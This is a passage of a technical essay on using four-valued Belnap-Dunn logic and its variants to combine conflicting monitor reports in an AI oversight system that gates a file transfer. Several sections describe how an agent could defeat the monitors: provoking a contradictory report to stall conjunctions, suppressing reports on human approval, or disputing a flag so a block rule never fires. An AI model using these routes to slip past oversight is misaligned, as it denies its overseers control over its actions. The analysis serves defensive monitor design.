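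Variable sharing also leads to a stronger guarantee. If some premises concern only the recipient and the rest concern only customer data and logging, any conclusion about customer data and logging that follows from all the premises already follows from the second group alone. Otherwise, there would be a record on which the premises about data and logging are at least true and the conclusion isn't. Changing the recipient's value to Both on that record would make the premises about the recipient at least true as well, however contradictory they are, and the conclusion would still fail. Classical logic gives the same guarantee only if the premises about the recipient are consistent.

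But a contradiction does affect the claims that depend on it. Suppose a company releases a file only when twenty conditions hold. If nineteen are True and the twentieth, the recipient's authorisation *a*, is Both, then the conjunction is Both. An agent that can provoke one false report about the recipient can therefore cast doubt on every conjunction that includes *a*, unless some other part is already reported false. That is much less power than being able to prove any claim at all, but it could be enough to delay a lot of legitimate work.

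### When another report arrives

At present, "*d* and not-*l*" has the value True only. If a fourth monitor now reports that *l* is true, meaning that logging was switched off, *l* changes from False only to Both, and "*d* and not-*l*" becomes Both too. It remains at least true because the earlier reports that support it are still in the record.

Restall proves that if one record contains everything in another, then every claim, simple or compound, that is told true on the smaller record is also told true on the larger one, and likewise for told false. This is because the rules combine bits only by "and", "or" and swapping, none of which can turn a result from 1 to 0 when an input changes from 0 to 1.

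A system can therefore store the answer "at least true" and rely on it until a monitor withdraws a report. It can't rely on True only in the same way, because the next report may change the value to Both, even if that report isn't about the disputed claim. For example, "*a* or *h*" is True only now, but it becomes Both if a monitor reports that no person approved.

For a claim built only with "and" and "or", the told-true bit never depends on any told-false bit. If a program checks only whether "*a* and *d*" is at least true, it gets a yes from Monitor 1's reports, and Monitor 2's denial that the recipient is authorised makes no difference. Bienvenu and colleagues found the same in a large family of knowledge bases, where four-valued reasoning on ordinary queries amounted to deleting the statements that say what things are not and answering classically from the rest. The program that reads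 the answer in an oversight system therefore has to check both bits, because blocking explosion is of little use if the program ignores denials.

### What an answer costs

Evaluating a claim on a given record takes little computation. The program goes through the formula once and does two bit operations for each "not", "and" or "or", so a condition with a thousand of these words takes about two thousand operations.

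Deciding entailment can be much harder, because the definition refers to every possible record. Four simple claims allow 4⁴, or 256, records, but twenty allow more than a trillion. Some methods are faster than checking every record, but none is known to be fast in every case. D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas recall that the problem is co-NP-complete, as is entailment in classical propositional logic. If an inference fails, a single record is enough to show it and is easy to check, but a valid inference may have no short proof.

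The proof turns a hard classical problem, deciding whether a set of premises is inconsistent, into a question about Belnap-Dunn logic. The premises are classically inconsistent exactly when, in Belnap-Dunn logic, they entail that at least one simple claim in them is contradictory. For the four claims about the file, that conclusion would be "(*a* and not-*a*) or (*d* and not-*d*) or (*h* and not-*h*) or (*l* and not-*l*)".

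Suppose the premises are inconsistent but are all at least true on some record where no claim is Both. Changing every Neither to True only would keep the premises at least true, by Restall's result, and would leave an ordinary assignment of true and false that satisfies them all, which is impossible. So any record that makes the premises at least true has some claim at Both, and the long conclusion is at least true there. If the premises are consistent, an ordinary assignment satisfies them and makes every part of the conclusion False only, so they do not entail it. A fast general test for Belnap-Dunn entailment would therefore also be a fast general test for classical contradictions, so changing the logic does not make that problem easier.

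D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas propose a way to limit the computing time. In their proof system, most steps draw out what a statement already contains. Only two rules require the reasoner to suppose something and work through the alternatives, and these suppositions can be nested. If a designer fixes the maximum depth of nesting, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The program then draws no invalid conclusions, but it may miss valid ones. A missed conclusion isn't always the safer error, because it could be the reason to stop a transfer.

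An oversight system that must produce a result before a file leaves will mostly need evaluation, since the record is fixed and the conditions are known at that point. It needs entailment when some of its premises are compound, or when designers want to check in advance that one policy condition always guarantees another, which can be done overnight.

### Using a classical solver

We can use an existing classical theorem prover for this by splitting each simple claim into two classical statements, *a*⁺ for "*a* is told true" and *a*⁻ for "*a* is told false". Monitor 1's report becomes *a*⁺ and Monitor 2's becomes *a*⁻. These don't contradict each other, because *a*⁻ is not the negation of *a*⁺. The prover can still derive "*a*⁺ or *q*⁺" from *a*⁺, but it can't then derive *q*⁺, because the premises don't include or imply the negation of *a*⁺.

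Rodrigues and Russo (1998), in *A Translation Method for Belnap Logic*, developed a translation of this kind. It uses a predicate "holds", which links a claim to true or false, and six axioms, one for each cell in the table of bit rules above. They proved that the translation captures exactly the valid inferences of Belnap's logic, so programmers can use existing classical provers.

This makes the choice of logic seem less important. The solver that answered yes to every question about the file was working correctly. The mistake was to give it "the recipient is authorised" as a fact when the system had only a report. *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic* (Ciucci and Dubois, 2019) translates the logic into a richer classical system whose basic statements mean "at least one source supports this". This richer system can also handle sources that report on compound claims.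 In it, one source can support *a* and another can support not-*a* without implying that any source supports "*a* and not-*a*". This avoids the step that made the conjunction rule suspicious.

Designers can still bring explosion back by accident. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a university database that lists Ann as an associate professor and as head of the AI chair. It also has rules that heads of chairs are full professors and that full professors are not associate professors. In classical logic, the contradiction proves that Ann is a course. Under the four-valued reading, Ann both is and is not an associate professor, and nothing follows about courses. But if the designer replaces the last rule with "it is impossible to be both a full and an associate professor", which is equivalent in classical logic, no four-valued interpretation satisfies the database, so everything follows again.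 The monitors' record would have the same problem if somebody added the sensible-looking rule that *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ can't both hold.

The main purpose of their paper is to let users ask for answers with uncontradicted support. It uses description logic, a family of languages for stating which categories things belong to and how they are related. If a user marks a simple claim in a query as "exactly true", the system returns an answer only if the data support the claim and not its negation. A query for associate professors who teach a graduate course would normally return Ann. With both "associate professor" and "graduate course" marked, it returns only Diane, whose position nobody disputes. The database lists no course for her, but it has a rule that every professor teaches a graduate course.

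The test for whether a claim such as *d* is "exactly true" translates the problem into classical logic and checks that *d*⁺ follows and *d*⁻ does not. It can't instead require every interpretation of the data to make *d* true and not false, because even when the data contain only a report that *d* is true, nothing rules out interpretations that also make *d* false. With the file-transfer record, *d* passes and *a* fails. Because a claim passes only if there is no opposing support, a new report can remove an answer that an earlier query returned.

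This extra precision makes queries only a little harder to answer. If a language's rules never have an "or" in their conclusions, the time to answer such queries still grows only polynomially with the amount of data, as it does for classical queries. For more expressive languages, where classical queries are already hard, Bienvenu and colleagues found a slight increase in complexity.

The marker applies to simple claims, and this can change the result. Monitors disagree about *a* and have reported nothing about *h*, yet the tables give "*a* or *h*" the value True only. A program that checks only the compound therefore finds uncontradicted support for it, and would have to check *a* and *h* separately to detect the disagreement and the missing reports.

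## Whether truth tables can describe what monitors have said

In the file-transfer example, the tables give "*h* or not-*h*" the value Neither, even though we know without any monitor's report that a person either approved the transfer or didn't. This is an instance of a broader problem that Didier Dubois, a French computer scientist who works on reasoning under uncertainty, sees in Belnap's logic. In *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* (2008), he argued that the logic confuses truth values with states of information.

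The values Neither and Both describe the position of someone trying to find out whether a claim is true. Dubois (2011), in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, defines an agent as uncertain about a proposition if it doesn't know the proposition's truth value. He lists conflicting reports as one cause of uncertainty, along with missing information and random variation.

Belnap could agree so far, since his values were always about what the computer had been told. The harder part of the objection concerns his truth tables, which require the logic to be truth-functional, meaning that the value of a compound claim depends only on the values of its parts. *Degrees of truth, Ill-Known sets and contradiction*, another of Dubois's papers, argues that ignorance and contradiction don't behave truth-functionally, and raises the same objection to several kinds of fuzzy and rough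 sets.

Truth tables can't fully describe what monitors have said. Suppose no monitor has reported on *h*. "*h* or *h*" means the same as *h*, so its value should be Neither, while "*h* or not-*h*" should be true. But "not" leaves Neither unchanged, so both claims combine two parts with the value Neither. Any table must therefore give them the same value and get at least one of them wrong. Disputed claims have the same problem. If monitors disagree about *a*, the tables return Both for "*a* or *a*" and for "*a* or not-*a*", although no monitor has disputed the second.

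The method of supervaluations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (2010) describes, gets both answers right when the only problem is missing information. We fill each gap with true or false in every possible way, and count a compound claim as true if it comes out true every time. "*h* or not-*h*" passes this test and "*h* or *h*" doesn't. The method fails when reports contradict each other, because no assignment of true and false agrees with both Monitor 1 and Monitor 2 about the recipient.

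### The reply to Dubois

Wansing and Belnap (2010) replied to Dubois in *Generalized truth values*. According to Ciucci and Dubois, Wansing and Belnap objected to interpreting the computer's items of information as beliefs.

This is a reasonable objection. We expect someone who believes two things separately to believe them together, and a sensible person to accept that a manager either approved or didn't, but we don't expect either of a list of reports. No monitor reported "*h* or not-*h*", so if the value describes only what monitors reported, the value Neither is accurate for that sentence.

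But no monitor reported "*a* or *d*" either, and the tables give it the value True only. The system already derives claims that nobody reported, so "nobody reported it" can't fully explain why it derives this one and not the other. A better defence is that the tables compute something narrower than they seem to. In Ciucci and Dubois's translation, "*a* and *d* is told true" means only that some source supports *a* and some source supports *d*. It leaves open whether any source supports the two together.

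Dubois seems to have accepted the point about beliefs. His later system with Ciucci doesn't automatically join claims that different sources support, which they describe as closer to Belnap's idea of merely collecting information. He has kept the other half of the objection. *Reasoning about ignorance and contradiction* (2012) argues that truth-functional tables can express and prove less than a logic with explicit statements about information, and that the explicit logic keeps the classical tautologies.

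### Evaluating each monitor's reports separately

Ciucci and Dubois's alternative keeps each source's statements together and uses classical logic to work out what follows from them, one source at a time. It starts with every possible situation, meaning every combination of true and false for the simple claims. Each source's statements rule out some of these situations. A source supports a claim if the claim is true in every situation the source leaves open.

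They represent the combined information by a function β, called a Boolean capacity. For a set *A* of situations, β(*A*) is 1 if at least one source's remaining situations all lie inside *A*, and 0 if there is no such source. The function gives 0 to the empty set and 1 to the set of all situations, and it never goes down when *A* grows. To find the status of a claim, the system computes β twice, for the situations where the claim is true and for those where it is false:

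| β where the claim is true | β where it is false | Status | Corresponding value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | supported | True only |
| 0 | 1 | rejected | False only |
| 1 | 1 | conflicting | Both |
| 0 | 0 | unknown | Neither |

"*h* or not-*h*" is true in every situation, so it is supported even if no monitor has reported on *h*. "*a* and not-*a*" is rejected, even though *a* is conflicting. The compliance search for "(*d* and *h*) or (*d* and not-*h*)" missed a file with customer data under the tables, but it finds the file under this method. Monitor 1 and Monitor 3 each reported *d*, and the longer claim follows classically from *d*, so both of them support it. The method leaves the conflict about the recipient in place, unlike methods that merge sources into one consistent view.

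Ciucci and Dubois compare the two approaches on an example adapted from Revesz's work on merging knowledge bases. It has three sources and three claims, *a*, *b* and *c*. They give the claims no meaning, but we can let *a* be "the recipient is authorised" as before, *b* "the recipient has a valid contract" and *c* "the recipient is on the partner list". For some other transfer, the sources state:

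- Source 1: *a* or *c*; not-*b*
- Source 2: not-*a*; *b* if and only if *c*
- Source 3: *a*; *b*

Three claims give eight possible situations. We can write each situation as three digits for *a*, *b* and *c*, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Source 1 leaves open 100, 001 and 101, Source 2 leaves open 000 and 011, and Source 3 leaves open 110 and 111. No situation is open for all three sources.

Belnap's computer can only store what the sources report about simple claims. Sources 2 and 3 disagree about *a*, Sources 1 and 3 disagree about *b*, and no source settles *c*. So the tables start from *a* = Both, *b* = Both and *c* = Neither. Here are the results for five compound claims:

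| Claim | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source by source | Belnap's tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | false | false | true | conflicting | Both |
| *a* and *b* and *c* | false | false | open | rejected | False only |
| *a* or *c* | true | open | true | supported | True only |
| *a* and not-*b* | open | false | false | rejected | Both |
| *a* or *b* | open | open | true | supported | Both |

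The methods agree on the first three claims and differ on the last two. Source 3 supports "*a* or *b*", and no source denies it. Source 2 denies *a* but leaves open whether the recipient has a contract, and Source 1 denies *b* but leaves open whether the recipient is authorised. The tables combine these two partial denials into a denial of the whole claim. Similarly, they combine Source 3's support for *a* with Source 1's denial of *b* to produce support for "*a* and not-*b*", which no source supports, since Source 3 also affirms *b* and Source 1 leaves *a* open.

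It sometimes seems reasonable for a system to combine reports from different monitors. *The Value of the One Value* (Kapsner and Rivieccio, 2023) gives the example of a computer that learns from Anne that it is raining in Amsterdam and from Ben that it is raining in Berlin. Neither knows about both cities, but the computer seems entitled to conclude that it is raining in both, provided nobody has reported otherwise.

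An oversight system needs this kind of conclusion all the time, because its monitors are specialised. Suppose Monitor 1 in the file-transfer example crashes before reporting anything. Monitor 3 still reports that the file holds customer data (*d*), and Monitor 2 that logging stayed on (not-*l*). The tables give "*d* and not-*l*" the value True only. If we evaluate each monitor's reports separately, it is unknown, because no single monitor has reported both parts. I doubt that many designers would accept this to get "*h* or not-*h*" right. Ciucci and Dubois describe an additional rule that would restore the conclusion by joining any two supported claims that are consistent with each other.

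Their method also assumes that each source is consistent, since no situation fits everything a self-contradictory source says. If a language model reports *a* true in one paragraph and false in the next, the designers would have to split it into two sources, one for each answer, and decide which of its other reports belong to each. The system also has to store every monitor's statements, instead of two bits per claim, and run a classical entailment test on each monitor for each question.

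### Reports on compound claims

Avron and colleagues keep the tables but let some entries allow more than one value. Their sources can report on compound claims, which the two-bit record couldn't store, as well as simple ones. Suppose a monitor detects that a release gate has opened, and its only information about the gate is that it opens for authorised recipients or approved transfers. The monitor could then report "*a* or *h*" without reporting either part.

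With such reports, the values of the parts no longer settle the value of the whole. Some cells of the table therefore contain two options, and logicians call such tables non-deterministic. This is the one for "or":

| or | True only | Both | Neither | False only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True only** | True only | True only | True only | True only |
| **Both** | True only | Both | True only | Both |
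| **Neither** | True only | True only | True only *or* Neither | True only *or* Neither |
| **False only** | True only | Both | True only *or* Neither | False only *or* Both |

The system works out both bits from the reports, so it doesn't choose between the options at random. "*A* or *B*" is told false exactly when both parts are told false, as before, but it can be told true through either part or through a report on the whole claim. If *A* and *B* are both Neither and a monitor reports "*A* or *B*", the value of the whole claim is True only. If no monitor reports it, the value stays at Neither. The table for "and" has a mirror-image set of options. For example, two True only parts can give Both, because a monitor may deny that the two hold together without denying either one.

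Information also passes from a compound claim to its parts when only one possibility remains. If a monitor reports that "*A* or *B*" is false, both *A* and *B* become told false. Avron and colleagues mention, but don't investigate, a stronger procedure that would follow the classical tables completely. There, if "*A* or *B*" is told true and *A* is told false, *B* becomes told true. This is disjunctive syllogism, so the two reports about the recipient would again make every claim told true.

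The non-deterministic tables answer only part of Dubois's objection. They allow "*h* or not-*h*" to be True only, but don't require it, so the value stays at Neither until a monitor reports that tautology. They also still combine reports from different monitors. If one monitor reports that *a* is true and another reports that *a* is false, "*a* and not-*a*" is told true. Avron and colleagues justify this by assuming that the system discards the source of each report after collecting them.

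Ciucci and Dubois work out what the tables would look like without that assumption, and they determine very little. If *A* and *B* are each True only, "*A* and *B*" can have any of the four values. If one monitor reported both parts and nobody objects, the value is True only. If the two reports came from different monitors, it is Neither. If a further monitor reports that *A* and *B* don't hold together, True only becomes Both, and Neither becomes False only. Someone who wants the source-by-source answer therefore has to go back to the reports, because no table of values contains enough information to compute it.

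### A clean answer from a disputed claim and an unreported one

Suppose the company allows a transfer if the recipient is authorised (*a*) or a person approved it (*h*). The tables give "*a* or *h*" the value True only, so the system returns an unqualified yes, although the monitors disagree about *a* and have reported nothing about *h*.

Kapsner and Rivieccio call this a "famous oddity" and note that Anderson and Belnap had already mentioned it. They discuss a parallel case from the philosophy of language. Suppose we give one middle value to sentences whose description fits nothing, such as "the present King of France is bald", and the other to sentences with an empty name, such as "Vulcan is large", where Vulcan is a supposed planet that turned out not to exist. The same tables then make "the present King of France is bald or Vulcan is large" true, though nobody should assert either half.

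In the file transfer, Monitor 2's denial drops out of the result because an "or" counts as told false only if both its parts have been reported false, and no monitor has reported *h* false. If a monitor reported that no person approved, the result would be disputed again, so leaving *h* unchecked hides a dispute that checking and finding no approval would reveal. An agent that can't remove Monitor 2's warning could still neutralise it by keeping the other monitors from reporting on *h*.

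Evaluating the monitors separately gives the same answer, although the three-source example might suggest otherwise. Monitor 1 reports *a*, and "*a* or *h*" follows from it. Monitor 2 reports that *a* is false but doesn't report on *h*, so a person may still have approved, which would make "*a* or *h*" true. Monitor 3 has reported on neither. One monitor supports the claim and none rejects it, so its status is supported. This isn't special to the example, since True is the only value for Both-or-Neither in Ciucci and Dubois's tables and in those of Avron and colleagues.

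So the oddity comes from mistakenly treating "never told false" as "safe", not from truth-functionality. Monitor 2 hasn't refuted "*a* or *h*", but it has disputed its only support.

In the three-source example, *a* was also Both, *c* was Neither, and "*a* or *c*" came out True only. But Source 1 had stated "*a* or *c*" outright, so the claim had support that didn't depend on the dispute about *a*. In the file transfer, the claim has no such support. The two methods return the same answer in both cases, although it is justified only in the three-source example.

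One remedy is to add values. Kapsner proposed a system of six, with one new value for claims that are "contestedly true" and another for their negations:

```
            True only
                |
         Contestedly true
            /       \
         Both      Neither
            \       /
         Contestedly false
                |
            False only
```

"And" and "or" follow from this order as before. "*a* or *h*" is now Contestedly true, and a program can be written not to treat that as a yes. Kapsner showed that if True only is the sole designated value, the six values yield strong Kleene logic, an older three-valued logic of true, false and undecided. Kapsner and Rivieccio admit that it is debatable whether Kapsner found a satisfying interpretation for the new values. The system has received little attention.

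The other remedy keeps the four values and adds a check. An "or" counts as cleanly true only if at least one of its parts is True only. "*a* or *d*" passes because of *d*, and "*a* or *h*" fails. The program has to apply the check to every "or" inside a longer condition, since "(*a* or *h*) and *d*" would otherwise pass. Before checking, it should use the De Morgan rules to move each "not" inwards until it applies to a simple claim. It should then count not-*l* as cleanly true only if *l* is False only.

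For conditions of this kind, the two remedies allow the same transfers. In the six-valued diagram, every value except True only is at or below Contestedly true, so an "or" has the top value only if one of its parts does. The check is easier to add to an existing system, but the six values give reviewers a label they can read.

Alarms need the same care. Suppose the company raises an alarm if the recipient is not authorised and nobody approved. The tables give "not-*a* and not-*h*" the value False only, so the alarm stays off, even though one monitor has reported that the recipient is unauthorised and nobody has found an approval. With six values, the condition is Contestedly false. If the program uses the check instead, it should dismiss the alarm only if the opposite condition, "*a* or *h*", passes, which it doesn't.

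Both remedies are conservative and will sometimes reject a well-supported claim. They still reject "*h* or not-*h*". They also reject "*a* or *h*" when a monitor has seen the release gate open and reports the whole claim directly, because they check only its parts. The designers can avoid this by recording "the release gate opened" as a separate simple claim with its own two bits, and naming it in the condition for release.

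## Why if-then rules fail under contradiction, and the repairs

A company states much of its policy in rules such as "if the transfer is flagged, block it". To apply such a rule, a program needs detachment, also called modus ponens, which lets it infer *B* from *A* and "if *A* then *B*". Belnap-Dunn logic has no conditional that allows this step.

It has only "and", "or" and "not", so the obvious way to write "if *A* then *B*" is the material conditional, "not-*A*, or *B*". In classical logic this works by disjunctive syllogism, which Belnap-Dunn logic rejects. The record that refutes explosion, with *a* Both and *q* False only, refutes detachment too:

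| Claim | Value |
|---|---|
| *a* | Both |
| not-*a* | Both |
| not-*a*, or *q* | Both |
| *q* | False only |

The premises *a* and "not-*a*, or *q*" are both at least true but *q* is not, so detachment is invalid. A logic that rejects disjunctive syllogism therefore needs a different "if" to keep detachment. Antunes and Rodrigues (2024), in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic*, call the lack of such a conditional a drawback of Belnap-Dunn logic.

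### How a dispute disables a safety rule

The rule about flags, written as a material conditional, is "not flagged, or block". Suppose one monitor reports that a transfer deserves a flag and another reports that it doesn't. The second report is enough to make the rule at least true, whether or not the system blocks the transfer, so the rule gives the program no reason to block it. An agent trying to send a file can therefore get around the rule by getting one monitor to contradict the flag, even if the flag is never withdrawn.

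If the program draws only the conclusions its premises entail, the rule never fires, even when the flag is undisputed, because entailment must hold for every possible record, including those where the flag is Both. If the program also reads the "told false" bit and finds that it is 0, it can exclude "not flagged" and conclude that it must block. With this check, the rule works for undisputed flags but still fails for disputed ones.

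If-then rules also fail when monitors are silent. The logic has no tautologies, so even "if a person approved, then a person approved" is not at least true when no monitor has reported on approval. This makes the conditional a poor way to express that one claim follows from another.

### Rules as instructions

The simplest repair is to keep rules out of the logic. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* cites a 1976 argument by Shapiro and Wand that an if-then statement in a question-answering system has "imperative as well as declarative content". It serves as an instruction to check *A* in order to find out whether *B* is true. Many rule engines work in the other direction. When the "told true" bit of *A* changes to 1, the engine sets the "told true" bit of *B*, or issues the order that *B* describes. The engine ignores the "told false" bit of *A*, so a monitor that denies the flag no longer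 disables the block.

Explosion doesn't return, because the engine takes only the steps its rules list. Han (2020), in *Implementing Belnap-Logical Conflation and Implication Operators in Answer Set Programming*, makes this point about answer set programming, in which a solver works out which sets of facts a list of rules supports. The original version with explicit negation did explode, but only because it included a clause, added to agree with classical logic, that made every contradiction yield everything.

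An instruction, unlike a claim, has no truth value, so monitors can't report it false and the program can't use it as a premise in a longer argument. Suppose a classifier reports that a file holds customer data or trade secrets, but can't tell which. The company has one rule to encrypt customer data and another to encrypt trade secrets. A person reading both rules would encrypt the file, but a simple rule engine acts only on a report that confirms customer data or one that confirms trade secrets. If neither comes, the file goes out unencrypted.

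Shapiro and Wand's system recovers some of this ability. The program can assume *A* and derive consequences from it. If it derives *B*, and the origin set of *B* (the list of assumptions used in the derivation) includes *A*, it can store "if *A* then *B*" as a new rule. Checking the origin set prevents it from storing rules whose conditions are irrelevant to their conclusions. But the program is then reasoning about rules again, so it needs a logic for them.

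### A conditional with detachment

Arieli (1999), in *Multiple-Valued Logics for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a thesis supervised by Arnon Avron, adds a conditional to the logic. "If *A* then *B*" takes the value of *B* when *A* is at least true, and is True only otherwise:

| *A* \ *B* | True only | Both | Neither | False only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True only** | True only | Both | Neither | False only |
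| **Both** | True only | Both | Neither | False only |
| **Neither** | True only | True only | True only | True only |
| **False only** | True only | True only | True only | True only |

The conditional is told true if *A* is not told true or *B* is told true. It is told false if *A* is told true and *B* is told false.

Detachment holds by design, because the conditional has the same value as *B* whenever *A* is at least true. If *A* and the conditional are both at least true, *B* must be too, so the flag rule fires even when the flag is Both. The deduction theorem also holds, meaning that *B* follows from some premises together with *A* exactly when "if *A* then *B*" follows from those premises alone. Reasoning by cases works too, so the file that holds customer data or trade secrets gets encrypted. Arieli shows that when a policy uses only "and", "or" and this conditional, without "not",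 its valid inferences are exactly the classical ones.

Arieli uses the material conditional alongside the new one in a standard puzzle. Penguins are birds and penguins don't fly, without exception, so these rules use the new conditional. "Birds fly" is a rule of thumb, so it uses the material one. Tweety and Fred are birds, and we then add that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic would now let us prove anything about either of them. Arieli's system derives that Tweety is a bird and a penguin and doesn't fly, and its conclusions about Fred stay the same. However, it never derives that Fred flies, although nothing suggests that he doesn't. The material conditional is therefore safe for rules of thumb mainly because so little follows from it, and a company can't rely on it to stop a file.

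The new conditional loses contraposition, the step from "if *A* then *B*" to "if not-*B* then not-*A*". Suppose a company has the rule "if a recipient is authorised, the recipient has a valid contract". For a new recipient, monitors report that there is no valid contract and report nothing about authorisation. The rule is True only, because no monitor has reported its condition true. But "not authorised" is Neither, so it doesn't follow, and a second rule that blocks unauthorised recipients isn't triggered. The designers have to add a separate rule that a recipient without a valid contract is not authorised.

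Losing contraposition also has an advantage. Suppose a rule says "if a recipient is authorised, there is a contract". Every monitor agrees that the recipient is authorised, but two disagree about the contract. With contraposition, the report that there is no contract would make the authorisation disputed too. Without it, only the contract is disputed. A designer can define a stronger conditional that requires both "if *A* then *B*" and "if not-*B* then not-*A*". It has detachment and contraposition, but the deduction theorem fails for it.

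The new conditional also causes a problem for programs that store their answers. Restall's result, that new reports never remove the "told true" bit of a compound claim, doesn't extend to this conditional. In the file-transfer example, "if *h* then *l*" is True only, because no monitor has reported an approval. If a monitor now reports one, the conditional takes the value of *l* and becomes False only. Arieli uses this difference to prove that no combination of "and", "or" and "not" can define the conditional. A rule that the company sets as a premise stays in force, but a program can't evaluate a conditional on yesterday's record, store the result and rely on it today.

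Nelson's logic N4, which Antunes and Rodrigues extend, avoids this problem with a constructive conditional. It treats the record as a series of stages, where reports can be added but never removed. "If *A* then *B*" holds at a stage only if, at that stage and every possible later one, *B* is told true whenever *A* is. Once the conditional holds, it holds at every later stage. But the program can no longer compute it from the current bits alone, because it depends on what could be reported later.

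The negation of "if *A* then *B*" and the claim "*A* and not-*B*" entail each other, but their negations don't. Negating the first gives back the new conditional, and negating the second gives the material conditional. A program that simplifies formulas can therefore change the answer if it replaces one with the other inside a longer formula.

Middelburg (2026), in *The Most Natural Paradefinite Logic Relative to Classical Logic*, argues that this conditional is the closest to classical logic. He states classical logic as a list of conditions and deletes two, the one that makes a contradiction imply every claim and the one that requires a claim or its negation to hold. What remains is Belnap-Dunn logic with this conditional and a constant for falsity, a statement that is False and not True on every record. This is a good argument for anyone who wants to change classical logic as little as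 possible, but a safety rule may need a different conditional. Han finds no single correct conditional for program rules and builds a general one that covers several, so that a program can use different ones together.

Designers can also bring explosion back by using the falsity constant to forbid disputes. With the rule "if *a* and not-*a*, then falsity", every claim follows as soon as two monitors disagree about *a*.

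### Marking claims as reliable

Classical inference does no harm to claims that monitors never dispute, so logicians have also tried labelling those claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces paraconsistent logic in Brazil to Newton da Costa's doctoral dissertation of 1963, and a group there still works on what are now called logics of formal inconsistency. These add an operator that marks a claim as consistent. Most of them assume that every claim or its negation holds, which doesn't suit monitors that may be silent. The logics of evidence and truth, which Carnielli and Rodrigues introduced in 2015, add a similar operator to Belnap-Dunn logic. Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, give its two basic rules:

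- from "*A* is reliable", *A* and not-*A*, infer anything
- from "*A* is reliable", infer "*A* or not-*A*"

With the mark, detachment works again even for the material conditional. Suppose the program has marked the flag as reliable and a monitor has reported it. The rule "not flagged, or block" leaves two cases. In the first, "not flagged" holds and contradicts the report. Because the flag is marked, anything follows from that contradiction, including "block". In the second, "block" holds directly, so the program blocks in both cases.

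The mark is a much stronger statement than the value True only, which records that no monitor has yet reported the claim false. Borja Macías and colleagues compare the mark to being unwilling to change one's mind about a question, even if one doesn't know the answer. In their example, we may not know whether a mathematical conjecture is true, but we know that it is either true or false and can't be both. If the system marks *a* as reliable in the file-transfer example, it can prove from the two reports about the recipient that a person approved. A wrong mark therefore causes the failure that the logic was meant to prevent.

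The mark is safest on claims about the record itself. Antunes and Rodrigues apply classical logic to claims about whether a name refers to anything in the database, because the program can look that up even when its sources conflict. "Some monitor has reported that the transfer deserves a flag" is also a claim about the record. It is either true or false on any given record, never both, even if the monitors disagree about whether the transfer deserves a flag. A company that wants any flag to stop a transfer should base its rule on that claim.

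In the system that Borja Macías and colleagues use, marks also carry over to compound claims. It has six values, the usual four plus "reliably true" and "reliably false". If one part of an "and" claim is reliably false, the whole claim is too, however much monitors disagree about the rest. In the file-transfer example, a reliable finding that logging stayed on would make "*a* and *l*" reliably false, despite the dispute about the recipient.

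Someone still has to decide which claims get the mark. The program could mark every currently undisputed claim, but it would then have to withdraw marks as reports arrive, which amounts to assuming consistency by default. A disputed flag would also get no mark, so the original rule still wouldn't block the transfer.

### Leaving the last step to the reasoner

Beall (2013) argues in *Free of Detachment* that we don't need detachment in our logic. From *A* and "not-*A*, or *B*", we can still infer the weaker conclusion "*B*, or *A* is contradictory". This inference is also valid in Belnap-Dunn logic. If *B* isn't told true, the second premise can be told true only because not-*A* is, and then *A* is contradictory.

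According to Beall, people who think they are using modus ponens first draw this weaker conclusion, then reject the contradiction and accept *B*. Only the first step is logic. The second relies on a principle of sensible reasoning, "reject contradictions", which can have exceptions. Beall takes this division from Gilbert Harman, who argued that logic describes what follows from what, while a theory of reasoning describes how to change one's mind. Logic makes it irrational to accept the premises and reject both *B* and the contradiction, but it doesn't determine which of the two to accept.

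The idea applies to more than detachment. Beall works with a relative of Belnap-Dunn logic in which every claim is true, false or both. In that logic, any classically valid inference remains valid if we add to its conclusion "or one of the simple claims in the premises is contradictory". Someone who can reject all those contradictions can therefore draw the original conclusion. In Belnap-Dunn logic we must also assume that each simple claim in the conclusion is true, false or both, because the monitors may not have reported on it.

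Curry's paradox gives Beall another reason to avoid new conditionals. It can arise when a conditional allows detachment in a language that can describe its own truth. Suppose the sentence "if this sentence is true, then *q*" is true. Then *q* follows by detachment. This shows that if the sentence is true, then *q*, which is what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore true, and *q* follows, whatever *q* is. Conditionals that escape this problem tend to be complicated. But monitors report on recipients and log files, not on the truth of their own reports, so an oversight system can use Arieli's conditional without worrying about the paradox.

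Beall's account works well when no monitor disputes a flag. The logic yields "block, or the flag is contradictory", and because no monitor has denied the flag, the program rejects the second alternative and blocks. When monitors disagree, their reports already contradict each other. It is reasonable to assume that the transfer in reality either deserves a flag or doesn't, so one of the two reports is wrong, but "reject contradictions" doesn't identify which. Beall expects to accept contradictions only in rare and strange cases, such as "this sentence is not true", whereas monitors disagree about ordinary transfers all the time.

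### Two incompatible orders

Suppose the company has two rules: "if authorised, allow" and "if not authorised, block". In the file-transfer example, *a* is Both. The two rules then give these results, counting only what follows from the reports and the rules:

| Treatment of the rules | *a* reported only true | *a* reported true and false |
|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | no order | no order |
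| Instructions | allow | allow and block |
| Arieli's conditional | allow | allow and block |
| Material conditional, with *a* marked reliable | allow | every claim follows |
| Beall's account | allow, once the reasoner rejects a contradiction | no order |

If the rules are instructions, both fire because "told true" and "told false" are both 1 for *a*. If they use Arieli's conditional, both orders follow because *a* and not-*a* are both at least true. Either way, the system has derived two orders that it can't carry out together. It hasn't derived everything, since it still can't prove that a person approved, and its conclusions about customer data and logging are unaffected. But if the designers write "block" as "not-allow", *allow* becomes Both, and the contradiction carries over from the recipient to the decision.

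The outcome then depends on code that perhaps nobody thought of as policy. If the program executes orders as they arrive and the order to allow comes first, the file is gone before the block takes effect. If *a* is Neither, no rule fires, and the outcome depends on what the program does when it has no orders.

Adding a rule against both allowing and blocking the same transfer doesn't resolve the conflict. If the rule is written as "not both allow and block", both orders remain, and it follows that at least one of them is contradictory, but not which one. If it is written with the falsity constant, as "if allow and block, then falsity", every conclusion follows from the two orders.

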